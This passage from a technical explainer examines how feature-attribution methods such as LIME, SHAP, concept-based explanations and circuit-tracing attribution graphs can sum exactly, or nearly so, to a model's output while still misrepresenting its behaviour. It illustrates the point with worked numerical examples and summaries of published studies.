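r = [f(x) − g(x)] + [g(x) − φ₀ − Σφᵢ]

The first bracket is the substitute's error on this input. The second is the part of the substitute's output that the contributions don't account for. For a linear substitute the second bracket is zero, because a linear model's output is an intercept plus one term per feature. The whole gap is then the substitute's error, and comparing the sum with g(x) instead of f(x) would miss it, as with a converted copy of a model. If a substitute for the delivery model predicts 18 minutes where the model predicts 19, its contributions can add up to exactly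 18 and still leave a minute of the model's prediction unexplained.

### How LIME fits its line

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out how LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, arrives at its linear model:

1. Describe the input as a list of simple parts, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image, and mark each part 1 for "present".
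2. Make perturbed copies, or neighbours, by switching random parts off. In an image this means greying out patches. The number of parts left on is random too, so some neighbours are nearly intact and others nearly empty.
3. Run the real model on every neighbour.
4. Give each neighbour the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original input and σ is the kernel width. A small σ puts most of the weight on close neighbours.
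5. Pick K parts with the lasso, a regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and fit those K again by weighted least squares.

The coefficients are the contributions, and the intercept, which most implementations include, is φ₀. Every part is present in the original input, so the substitute's output for that input is the intercept plus all the coefficients.

Step 5 minimises the weighted squared error over all the neighbours. The original input has a distance of zero and therefore the largest weight of any point, but that weight is only 1, and Ribeiro and colleagues' timing example uses 5,000 samples. The fitted line will miss the original input whenever that lowers the total error. KernelSHAP avoids this by giving the full input infinite weight.

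The delivery model has only four possible cases, so we can calculate the fit exactly. Suppose each feature that differs from the wet rush hour multiplies a case's weight by q, so a smaller q means a narrower kernel.

| q | Intercept | Rain | Rush hour | Substitute's output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 18 | +1 |
| 1/2 | 8.22 | 4.67 | 5.67 | 18.56 | +0.44 |
| 1/10 | 6.69 | 5.64 | 6.64 | 18.97 | +0.03 |

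With equal weights, the contributions happen to equal the Shapley values, but the intercept is 9 instead of 10, which leaves a gap of 1. Narrowing the kernel almost removes the gap, but it also moves the contributions towards 6 and 7, the values from removing one feature at a time, and lowers the intercept towards 6. The model never predicts less than 10 minutes, its prediction for a dry, off-peak delivery. Adding the contributions in the last row to this real baseline of 10 gives 22.27 minutes and a gap of −3.27. A LIME explanation can therefore have almost no gap and still depend on an intercept that is far from the model's prediction at the baseline.

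Sparsity also adds error. If a text has 30 relevant words and K is 6, the other 24 get no coefficient, and the intercept and the six remaining coefficients absorb what they can of the missing effects. The choice of parts can cause error too. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro", which no combination of present and absent patches can explain. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) adds that inputs with the same simple parts get the same substitute even if the model treats them differently. If two sentences contain the same words in a different order and the model scores them 0.9 and 0.5, a shared substitute must be wrong by 0.2 or more on at least one of them.

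### A gap that more samples cannot close

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved in *Explaining the Explainer* that LIME is generally not exact for tables of numbers, even when the real model is linear and no matter how many neighbours one draws.

The gap arises because LIME divides each numeric feature's range into bins, four by default, and replaces the value with a yes-or-no feature that records whether a neighbour is in the same bin as the original input. The substitute therefore gives the same output for every point in the original's bins. Garreau and von Luxburg's formula implies that, for a linear model, this output is the real model's output at the weighted average position of the neighbours in those bins. Suppose a model outputs 10 times a single feature, and the input is 0.6, in a bin that runs from 0 to 0.67. If the neighbours in the bin average 0.33, the substitute outputs 3.3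 and the model outputs 6, a gap of 2.7. Sampling more neighbours would make the estimate of 3.3 more precise but would not close the gap.

Garreau and von Luxburg repeated one such fit 100 times and found that the errors clustered around a nonzero value, as their formula predicted. They don't regard this as a fatal flaw, since LIME is meant to be interpretable and not to predict accurately, but they suggest treating the error as a hint about how reliable the explanation is.

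Garreau and von Luxburg showed that when LIME explains a linear model, each coefficient is proportional to the model's slope in that feature, so features that the model ignores get coefficients close to zero. But the constant of proportionality differs from feature to feature. For f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although both features matter equally. Reducing the kernel width from 1 to 0.53 made the second coefficient vanish, so a user would conclude that x₂ had no effect. This happens because, for a linear model, a coefficient is the difference between the average output inside the bin and outside it, other things equal, and at certain widths the two averages coincide.

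A follow-up, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), extends the analysis beyond linear models and shows that with many samples the coefficients again settle near a vector with an explicit formula. Getting the same answer from LIME with a new random seed is therefore evidence that the sample was large enough, but that answer can still be far from the model's output.

### Error at the point and fit in the neighbourhood

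People usually judge a LIME fit by its R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs over the neighbours that the line reproduces:

R² = 1 − Σπ(z)[f(z) − g(z)]² / Σπ(z)[f(z) − f̄]²

Here π(z) is a neighbour's weight and f̄ is the weighted average output. An R² of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 means the line does no better than a constant. The additivity gap, f(x) − g(x), measures the line's error only at the explained input x, so the line can fit well at x and poorly across the neighbours, or the reverse.

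Suppose a model has one numerical feature, the explained input has the value 3, and the five cases below carry equal weight.

| Feature value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 10 | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Best line for A | 2 | 12 | 22 | 32 | 42 |
| Model B | 26 | 8 | 20 | 12 | 34 |
| Best line for B | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 |

The line for model A has an R² of 0.93, which most users would accept, but it predicts 22 where the model outputs 30. The line for model B predicts the explained output exactly, yet its R² is 0.09. Its slope of 2 implies that the output rises by 2 when the feature goes from 3 to 4, but the real output falls by 8.

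Reducing model A's gap doesn't necessarily improve its explanation either. If the explained input is given 16 times the weight of each neighbour, the line's output there rises from 22 to 28 and the gap shrinks from 8 to 2. The slope remains 10, so the feature's contribution is 30 in both cases, and only the intercept changes, from −8 to −2.

Both figures are worth computing. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed estimating faithfulness on the sampled neighbours and showing the estimate to the user. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) repeats that users need to know how well the surrogate mimics the original near the input. An average over all inputs isn't enough if some people consistently get worse explanations. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) cites Dai and colleagues, who found that explanations of neural networks quite commonly differ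 in fidelity between groups.

### Kernel width and sampling

The usual argument for a narrow kernel is that any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough neighbourhood, so a smaller neighbourhood should give a better fit. *OptiLIME* (2020) tested this on a toy dataset with one variable and found that R² fell as the kernel widened, while the coefficients became more stable between runs. It treats the choice of width as a trade-off between fit and stability. *REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models* (2022) scored agreement at the explained input ("local concordance") separately from agreement around it ("local fidelity") for image classifiers. Both scores fell as LIME's width increased from 2 to 8. SHAP's local fidelity was lower than that of LIME with a width of 4.

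Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *s-LIME*, found that the argument fails when the kernel becomes very narrow. LIME creates neighbours by switching parts of the input on or off, so they can't be arbitrarily close to the original. Shrinking the kernel width σ only reduces their weight, until nearly all the weight is on the original input. A single point can't determine a slope, so LIME returns a constant with every coefficient at zero. This happened at σ = 0.1 for a random forest trained on wine data. Such an explanation may have no additivity gap, since the constant can equal the model's output, but it contains no information about the features.

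On the same data, widening LIME's kernel from the default of 0.75 to 100 changed the ranking of the features. In the two cases that Gaudel and colleagues plotted, R² never exceeded 0.6 and did not rise or fall steadily with width. The two sets of findings are compatible if R² is low both for very narrow kernels, which have too few effective neighbours, and for very wide ones, which cover too much curvature. Text explanations may be less sensitive to width. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) found that widening an already wide kernel hardly changed the explanations of linear models. In a simulation with a known structure, *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) got clearer results from narrower kernels, but notes that the width substantially affects the result and has to be tuned by hand.

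Gaudel and colleagues' own method, s-LIME, switches parts partly off, so its neighbours really do move closer as σ shrinks. They compared the two methods at the widths that gave the best average R²:

| Model and data | LIME | s-LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, diabetes | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Logistic regression, Compas (criminal records) | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| AlexNet, small photographs | 0.55 | 0.84 |
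| ResNet, FordA time series | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| Random forest, Compas | 0.30 | 0.30 |

LIME's scores are low for several of these models even at its best width. The comparison may favour s-LIME, because a smooth model is easy to fit in a tiny neighbourhood. But s-LIME was also better at finding the features that mattered. For the logistic regression on Compas, it identified all of them, while LIME identified 52%. s-LIME's advantage disappears for tree models, because their output is flat between splits and doesn't change within a small enough neighbourhood. It also can't handle text, because a word is either present or absent, with no values in between.

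R² was useful for choosing the width. Where Gaudel and colleagues could check which features the model really used, the widths with the highest R² also gave the best agreement with those features. For the ResNet, the best width ranged from 0.0001 to 0.02 across three inputs, so a single setting for a whole dataset would suit some inputs badly.

The explanation also depends on how the neighbours are made. Greying out patches produces different neighbours from replacing them with patches from other photographs, so the model's outputs and the fitted line differ too. An R² measured on one set of neighbours therefore doesn't carry over to another. Sarpong and Commey count the perturbation distribution among the assumptions that define an attribution.

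### Explanations in terms of concepts

Concept-based methods explain a prediction through properties such as "has wheels" instead of individual pixels. Many of them also use a substitute model. An image classifier turns a picture into a long list of internal numbers, then computes class scores from that list. The method adds an encoder that compresses the list into a few concept strengths and a decoder that rebuilds the list from them. The rest of the original model then computes a score from the rebuilt list. The concepts' contributions describe this score rather than the original one.

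Besides the additivity and attribution errors mentioned earlier, *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* defines a fidelity error. Each is a root-mean-square difference over many inputs:

| Error | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Fidelity error | The real score and the rebuilt score |
| Additivity error | The rebuilt score and the baseline plus contributions |
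| Attribution error | The real score and the baseline plus contributions |

The attribution error is the typical size of the gap r. It can't exceed the sum of the other two errors, though it can be smaller than either. Suppose the real score is 12, the rebuilt score is 9 and the baseline is 1. If the contributions total 8, adding the baseline gives 9, which matches the rebuilt score but misses the real one by 3. If they total 10, the result is 11, which misses the rebuilt score by 2 but the real one by only 1, because the two errors partly cancel.

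The additivity error is always zero when the decoder and the rest of the model together are affine, meaning that the score is a constant plus a weighted sum of the concept strengths. Concepts then have no joint effects, so adding a concept to the baseline, removing it from the full set and multiplying its strength by the gradient all give the same contribution, which is its weight times its strength. If "has wheels" has a strength of 2 and a weight of 1.5, it contributes 3 under all three rules. This case is common in practice because many concept methods have linear decoders and a classifier's last layer is usually affine. It applies to raw scores but generally not to probabilities.

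The attribution error then equals the fidelity error. The paper proves that this error is at most L times the decoder's error in reconstructing the internal numbers, where L is the largest factor by which the rest of the model can magnify a change in those numbers.

For curved models, the paper bounds the additivity error by

M × √E[‖C‖⁴]

where ‖C‖ is the length of the list of concept strengths, E is the average over inputs and M limits how fast the gradient can change. The proof compares the model with a straight-line approximation. Curvature can move the full score away from the line by at most M‖C‖²/2, and it can move the contributions by at most the same amount in total, which gives M‖C‖² for one input. If one treats rain and rush hour in the delivery model as two concepts, M is 4 and ‖C‖² is 2 at (1,1), so the bound is 8 minutes. The actual gap is 4 minutes in size for all three rules.

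The paper tested these results on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. For each of three random seeds, it drew 25,000 photographs, fitted the concepts on half and measured the errors on the other half. It tried five ways of finding concepts, with 5, 25 or 50 concepts each. For the four methods with affine decoders, the additivity error was below 0.00002, while the fidelity error was about 6 units of class score. So the typical gap from the real score was at least 300,000 times the error that a check against the rebuilt score would find.

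Better use of the same concepts would not have helped much. The paper fitted new versions of the prediction head, the part of the model that turns concept strengths into scores, and the best of them reduced the error by about 9% at most. Most of the missing information had probably been lost in the compression.

The fifth method had a curved decoder, and its additivity error depended on the attribution rule. The error was at most 0.25 for gradient-times-input but, with 50 concepts, reached 3.5 for adding concepts and 4.5 for removing them. The bounds on the attribution error held, but they were about 1,700 to 2,750, hundreds of times the actual errors, so they are of little use for judging an explanation. Using more concepts lowered the fidelity error but did not improve the attributions as much. When concepts were added one at a time, the attribution error hardly changed because the growing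 additivity error offset the gain in fidelity.

One remedy is to treat the part of the model's activations that the concepts miss as an extra concept, which multi-dimensional concept discovery can do. Together, the concepts then reconstruct the activations exactly, and if the model's head is affine, their contributions add up to the real score. The extra concept has no meaning that a person could name, but its size is visible.

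### Error nodes in language-model graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used the same method to explain language models. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The researchers trained a substitute, called a cross-layer transcoder, for the model's multilayer perceptrons, the blocks of neurons that do much of its computing between attention steps. The transcoder represents the same computation with millions of learned features, of which only a hundred or so are active at each token. Many of these features correspond to recognisable ideas, such as "say a word that starts with D".

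This substitute imitates the real model poorly when run on its own. For an 18-layer research model, the largest substitute had 10 million features and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. It predicted the same most likely next token as the real model on only half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had left out easy prompts, on which the real model was more than 80% confident. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable model, the reconstruction error was 21.7% even with 30 million features.

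To explain a particular prompt, researchers add the substitute model's errors back. At every layer and token, they calculate the difference between the real model's output and the substitute's, and insert it as a fixed quantity called an error node. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values for this prompt. The corrected substitute reproduces all of the real model's activations and logits exactly.

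The result is an attribution graph whose nodes are the active features, input tokens, error nodes and output logits. Each node contributes its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection, so an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 contribute 3. Because everything between the features is now linear, the contributions to a logit add up to it. A logit of 10 might consist of 5 from feature A, 3 from feature B and 2 from error nodes. Leaving out the error nodes would raise the additivity gap from zero to 2.

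The direct share of 20% understates what the graph leaves unexplained, because features A and B may themselves depend on error nodes further back. Ameisen and colleagues account for this by following every path. They take the absolute value of each contribution, or set negative ones to zero, and rescale the inputs of each node to add up to 1. If A is the resulting table of shares, the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length is

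B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose 60% of feature A's input comes from tokens and 40% from error nodes, and feature B's input is half and half. The tokens' influence on the logit is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the error nodes have the other 0.55. More than half of the influence comes from nodes that nobody can interpret.

The tokens' total, 0.45, is the graph's replacement score, which counts only paths that run all the way from the prompt to the output. The completeness score gives partial credit by averaging the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the output. Here the shares are 0.8 for the logit, 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.3, so the score is 1.25/1.8 ≈ 0.69.

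For one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 for a graph built from cross-layer transcoders. A graph of the same prompt built from single-layer transcoders had almost the same completeness score, 0.78, but a replacement score of 0.37. Path length probably explains much of the difference in replacement scores. If error nodes supply 20% of the input at every step, 64% of the influence still traces back to the prompt after two steps, and 41% after four. On another prompt, paths averaged 3.7 steps in the single-layer graph and 2.3 in the cross-layer graph.

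These scores also depend on how much of the graph one keeps. A full graph can have millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential nodes and count them as errors from then on. For a prompt about an acronym, the effect was:

| Share of influence to keep | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

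If completeness is 0.70 after pruning, the missing 0.30 thus includes both what the substitute never captured and features it captured but the graph leaves out. Raising the threshold can recover the omitted features. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues' *circuit-tracer* (2025), an open-source tool that builds such graphs for Gemma, Llama, Qwen and other open models, uses the same default of 0.80 for nodes and keeps 0.98 of the influence for connections. The two scores have become standard enough that *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* plans to report them for graphs of every US state capital.

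A large error share limits how far back anyone can trace a prediction. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for malware in scrambled spelling, which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Features related to refusal were active at the end of the prompt, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The contributions still added up to the logit, but the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal. The substitute model had probably learned little about such unusual text.

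A small error share is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the frozen attention patterns don't count as error. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The model presumably attended to the earlier "Sally" because "Aunt" came just before it. The graph traces the prediction to that earlier "Sally" but omits why the model attended to it, and no error node represents the omission.

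The error nodes also guarantee a match only on the original prompt, just as forcing LIME's line through the explained input would not guarantee a match on nearby inputs. Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph away from that prompt by changing features in both the real model and the corrected substitute and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers, especially in the size of the effects.

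## What an exact sum can still hide

An additivity gap of zero shows only that the baseline value and the contributions add up to the model's output. For the wet rush-hour delivery, the Shapley values of 4 minutes for rain and 5 for rush hour account for all 9 extra minutes, but rain alone adds only 2 minutes and rush hour alone adds only 3. Contributions of 9 and 0, or of 100 and −91, would also leave no gap. With ten features, there are 1,024 subsets, and adding a subset's contributions to the baseline value gives an implied output for that subset. The baseline value covers the empty subset and the additivity check covers the full one, so the other 1,022 implied outputs remain unchecked.

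*InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) writes the Shapley value in a form that extends the even split of the delivery model's joint 4 minutes to any number of features. Each feature gets its own effect plus an equal share of every joint effect it takes part in. These equal shares follow from requiring an exact sum and equal treatment of features with identical roles, as Sarpong and Commey point out, rather than from examining the model.

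A joint effect can even cancel a feature's own effect. Kumar and colleagues describe an admissions model, f = g + d − 2gd, where g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and d is 1 or −1 for two departments. The model admits anyone with a positive score. A woman applying to department 1 scores 0 and is rejected, while a man applying to the same department scores 2 and is admitted. Suppose the two features are independent and average zero. Her gender then raises the score by 1 when the department is unknown and lowers it by 1 when the department is known, so its Shapley value is 0. The department's value is also 0, and the sum is exact. An auditor looking for discrimination would see that gender contributed zero, even though changing it would have changed the decision.

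### Shapley residuals, step by step

The Shapley residual measures how far a feature is from having one fixed effect. Kumar and colleagues calculate it as follows:

1. Place every subset of the features at a corner of a cube and write its worth, v(S), at that corner. Two features make a square, and d features make a d-dimensional cube with 2ᵈ corners.
2. Each edge joins two subsets that differ by one feature. Give the edge the change in worth when that feature joins.
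3. For the feature under study, keep the values on its own edges, which are its marginal effects, and set all the other edges to zero.
4. Find new corner values whose differences along the edges come as close as possible to the numbers from step 3, by least squares. This is the projection.
5. Subtract the projected edge values from those in step 3. The remainders form the residual vector.

In the delivery model, the corners hold 0 for no features, 2 for rain, 3 for rush hour and 9 for both. For rain, the steps give:

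| Edge | Marginal effect of rain | Projection | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to rain | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Rush hour to both | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| Nothing to rush hour | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Rain to both | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The projection can't match rain's marginal effects because their total differs between the two routes from "nothing" to "both". It is 2 if rain comes first and 6 if it comes second. Differences between corner values must give the same total on every route, so least squares gives 4, which is rain's Shapley value. The same calculation therefore produces both the contribution and its residual.

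The norm of the residual vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, here √4 = 2. The norm of rain's marginal effects is √(2² + 6²) = 6.32, so the scaled residual is 2/6.32 = 0.32. In the additive model 10 + 4a + 5b, rain adds 4 minutes on both edges, so the projection fits perfectly and the residual is zero. The residual therefore differs between two models that have identical Shapley explanations.

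With two features, the residual's norm is always half the size of the joint effect. In the admissions example the joint effect is −2, so the residual's norm is 1, compared with a norm of 1.41 for gender's marginal effects of +1 and −1. The ratio of the two norms is 0.71, the highest possible with two features.

Adding the residuals of several features shows whether the group interacts with anything outside it. In the model x₁ + 2x₂x₃, only x₂ and x₃ have nonzero residuals. These cancel when added, so the two features interact only with each other.

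A nonzero residual can come from dependence between features in the data, even when the model contains no interaction. Kumar and colleagues consider the additive model x₁ + 3x₂ at the input (1, 1), with a correlation of α between the features. If the value function conditions on the known features, the contributions are 1 + α and 3 − α, and both residuals have a norm of 2α. If it fills in the unknown features independently, both residuals are zero.

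### Residuals in real data

Kumar and colleagues' clearest real example is a small decision tree that estimates the probability that an office is occupied from the light level and the hour. They used a dataset of 20,560 records and explained 1,000 test cases. In one cluster of cases, light had a Shapley value near zero but a large residual. For a light reading of 320 at hour 10, the expected predictions were:

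| | Hour unknown | Hour known |
|---|---|---|
| Light unknown | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Light known | 0.40 | 0.01 |

Knowing the light level raises the prediction by 0.16 if the hour is unknown and lowers it by 0.24 if the hour is known. The average is −0.04, which looks negligible on a chart. This contribution and the hour's −0.19 add up exactly to the prediction's fall from 0.24 to 0.01. The scaled residual for light is about 0.69, close to the two-feature maximum, so the small contribution comes from two large effects in opposite directions.

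They found less extreme versions of the pattern elsewhere. In a model of mortality, blood pressure had high residuals among middle-aged people. In a model of income, a person's sex usually contributed little, and its residuals were low for nearly all men. Among women, the residuals were low almost only for those living with a civilian husband, which suggests that sex and marital status interact in the model.

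The calculation requires the worth of every subset of features, which limits it to about 20 or 30 features, when the vectors already have between a million and a billion entries. Kumar and colleagues also caution that nobody had tested whether seeing residuals helps people make better decisions, and that users might misread residuals as they misread Shapley values.

### Giving joint effects their own numbers

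A residual warns that a feature interacts with others but doesn't put a figure on any particular combination. Interaction indices do. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, set out the general form. For a group S and a set T of other features already present, the joint effect is

Δ = Σ (−1)ˢ⁻ˡ v(T ∪ L)

where the sum runs over all subsets L of S, and s and l are the sizes of S and L. An index averages this quantity over the possible sets T. The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices use different weights for the average. With only rain and rush hour, T has to be empty, and the joint effect is 9 − 2 − 3 + 0 = 4.

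The Shapley values already include the joint minutes, so listing this 4 beside them would count those minutes twice. The total would be 4 + 5 + 4 = 13, which would bring back an additivity gap of −4. The Shapley-Taylor index, another extension of the Shapley value, avoids this by reporting 2 for rain, 3 for rush hour and 4 for the pair, which sum to 9.

Even interaction terms can mislead. In a Shapley-Taylor explanation that goes up to triples, the term for a pair measures only how the two features interact when no others are present. If a model multiplies three features and the baseline is all zeros, every pair has a term of 0, although each feature's effect depends entirely on the other two. The interaction appears only in the triple's term. Kumar and colleagues note that a feature's residual would reveal such a dependence at any order.

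The number of interaction terms grows quickly, with a hundred features forming 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. ProxySHAP, a method from Thies and colleagues, handles this by running the real model on a sample of feature subsets, fitting boosted trees to the results and computing the trees' interactions exactly. Across 54 datasets, it had lower errors than the leading alternatives, often by orders of magnitude. Some of the explained models were themselves boosted trees, which may favour the method, but it kept its advantage on neural networks and language models.

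ProxySHAP calculates interactions from trees that approximate the real model, so the results describe the trees. To correct for this, it can also estimate the interactions in the difference between the trees and the real model and add them to the result. This correction reliably improves single-feature contributions, but Thies and colleagues found that it can make estimates for larger groups worse, because its sampling error grows with the number of features and the size of the group. They recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features. For triples among 100 features, the number of sampled subsets should be far above 100² = 10,000. When they explained CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, the correction made the calculation about ten times slower without improving the result.

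### Interactions in language models

Language models have far more inputs than most models of tabular data, and a word's effect often depends on the words around it. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress", where masking "never" turns a positive review into a negative one. Methods that give one number per word credit both "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment, whereas SPEX assigns a separate term to the pair.

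SPEX finds such terms with a Fourier transform over masks. Each term has a fixed size, and its sign depends on whether an odd or even number of its words are masked. In this form, the delivery model is an average of 13.5 minutes plus terms of size 2 for rain, 2.5 for rush hour and 1 for the pair. Most terms are close to zero in the models Kang and colleagues studied, so SPEX can search for the large ones without listing every combination. It handles about 1,000 inputs, compared with around 20 for earlier interaction methods.

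Kang and colleagues measured the fit with R², weighting all subsets equally and estimating it from 10,000 random masks per input. SPEX improved on methods that assign one number to each feature by up to 20%. They also tested GPT-4o mini on a question about a trolley heading *away* from five people, which it got wrong 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the errors to the word "trolley", which appears twice. SPEX found a joint effect of both mentions with "pulling" and "lever", words associated with the standard trolley puzzle, which suggests that the model was answering that puzzle instead of the question.

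The method can fail when a model's behaviour isn't dominated by a few terms, and it needs many runs of the model, around 20,000 for 100 inputs. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of runs about tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large group of words has a strong joint effect, most of the groups formed by dropping one word do too. Boosted trees are good at finding this pattern. About 200 terms were enough to keep the fit, which was roughly 15% to 25% better than the lasso's with one coefficient per input.

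Butler and colleagues left SHAP out of their comparison because it had done much worse than the lasso in the SPEX experiments, with an R² below zero. This means that its contributions predicted the masked outputs less well than a constant would. An exact sum doesn't prevent this. Take a model that outputs 1 when three features are all present and 0 for the other seven subsets:

| Explanation | Intercept | Each contribution | Gap | R² over all eight subsets |
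|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | −0.90 |
| Best additive fit | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.43 |

The Shapley values account for the full output but imply 0.67 for every pair of features, where the model outputs 0. The best fit is closer overall but misses half of the output being explained. Neither describes the model well, because an accurate description requires a single term of 1 for the three features together.

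The R² comparison is somewhat unfair to Shapley values. In a 300-word review, nearly all possible masks hide about half the words, so R² mostly measures how well an explanation predicts the model's response to badly damaged text. Someone who wants to know why the model scored the intact review as it did may not care about that.

### Comparing the model with an additive one

Enouen and Liu propose a cheaper check that doesn't require estimating any interactions. A generalised additive model, or GAM, predicts with a constant plus one curve per feature:

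f(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d)

A generalized additive model (GAM) with only single-feature terms has no joint effects. If such a GAM, trained on the same data, matches the complex model's accuracy or reproduces its predictions, Enouen and Liu conclude that SHAP explanations are generally trustworthy on that dataset. If the GAM does clearly worse, either it needs better training or one number per feature isn't enough. On many ordinary tabular datasets, GAMs with single-feature and pairwise terms do as well as any other model, but Enouen and Liu found a large difference on a bird-photograph task.

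Checking that a GAM reproduces the model's predictions is a stronger test than checking that it matches the model's accuracy. An equally accurate GAM can still disagree with the model about individual cases, and it is the model's prediction that is being explained. For the delivery model, the best GAM is off by 1 minute in each of the four cases. The joint effect is 4 of the 9 minutes to be explained, even though the GAM's R² is 0.91.

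Passing the test doesn't guarantee that an explanation is reliable either. Enouen and Liu prove that Shapley values are fully reliable only for models without interactions, and under their definition, which conditions on the known features, correlated data can create interactions. Shapley values are therefore not fully reliable for some GAMs. For example, if the features of the model x₁ + 3x₂ have a correlation of 0.5, their contributions at (1, 1) are 1.5 and 2.5 instead of 1 and 3.

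### Is an exact sum worth requiring?

The argument for requiring an exact sum is that an explanation should account for the whole prediction. When a model sets an insurance premium, a customer can ask where every pound of the difference from the average came from, and contributions that leave out a third of it don't answer that question. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to models that answer questions about images. It treats the words of the question and the pieces of the image as players, and because their Shapley values sum exactly, it can divide each prediction completely between the question and the image. Checking the sum also tests the software, and has caught real faults in tree explainers.

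*ESENSC* (2026) keeps the exact sum while using only the subsets that contain none, one, all but one or all of the features. The computation it needs therefore grows only in proportion to the number of features. In tests, its attributions closely matched exact SHAP values.

Attributions can add up exactly to a model's output without showing whether the model combines its inputs or uses them independently. If a model can answer only by combining the question with the image, the Shapley value gives half the credit to each. A model that adds two independent hints, one from the question and one from the image, could get the same split.

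A more fundamental objection is that contributions with an exact sum can be useless for predicting what would happen if a feature changed. People use contributions for such predictions, for example to find out whether a higher income would help a rejected borrower or whether a watermark affects the reading of an X-ray. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this for methods that have an exact sum and are linear, which in their definition means that the method explains each part of a purely additive model separately. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions.

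Two models with a single feature show why. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. Model A's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, while Model B's rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point and then falls to 1. Both outputs change by 1 between the baseline and the input, so any method with an exact sum must give the feature a contribution of 1 in both models. But if each line continues in the same direction past the input, a small increase in the feature raises A's output and lowers B's. Feature interactions can't explain this difference, because there is only one feature. The contribution depends on the outputs at the baseline and the input, whereas the borrower's question is about the slope at the input.

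The theorem generalises this to any rule that uses a feature's contribution to decide whether the model's output is rising or falling near the input. The rule's success rate on the rising model it handles worst and its success rate on the falling model it handles worst can't sum to more than 1, and guessing by coin flip already gives a sum of 1. The proof constructs models that rise or fall as required near the input, then bends them further away until the contribution takes any chosen value. It therefore requires a class of models flexible enough to allow this, a feature with a range of values, and a baseline outside the neighbourhood of the input. Neural networks are usually flexible enough, but linear models aren't.

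Since this is a worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. In a simple family of curves, the contribution had the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the models. They then trained networks on eight standard datasets and compared the contributions with the effect of varying one feature at a time. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Simple gradients and LIME, which don't guarantee an exact sum, did better on some tables. On images they were no better than guessing either, so giving up the exact sum doesn't reliably solve the problem.

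Enouen and Liu reply that Shapley values work exactly where there are no interactions. This is consistent with the one-feature example because the two results concern different amounts of information. Bilodeau and colleagues allow the user one explanation of one input, but someone who plotted the feature's contribution at every value from 0 to 1 would recover the whole curve and could see that B falls. With interactions, even a full set of such plots can leave the model's behaviour ambiguous.

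An exact sum guarantees nothing about the effect of changing a feature, but practitioners treat it as if it did. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a clinical-trial study that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. The office-light example shows how that inference can fail. Bilodeau and colleagues advise stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly. For example, to find out how rain affects a rush-hour delivery, one can run the model without the rain and see the predicted time drop from 19 minutes to 13.

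Critics disagree about which requirement is at fault. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls the usual requirements "overly restrictive". It keeps linearity but gives up the exact sum. If a model uses only one feature, requiring an exact sum and zero contribution from unused features fixes that feature's contribution at f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the baseline. With linearity added, the explanation of any smooth model equals the slopes times the distances from the baseline, plus a remainder. The paper bounds that remainder by a quantity proportional to the model's maximum curvature and the number of features.

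So for nearly linear models, all such methods give similar answers and share the weaknesses of gradient-times-input. The argument is weaker for strongly curved models with many inputs, where the bound is loose enough to allow very different explanations. For a one-feature model, many people would consider f(x) − f(x′) the right answer.

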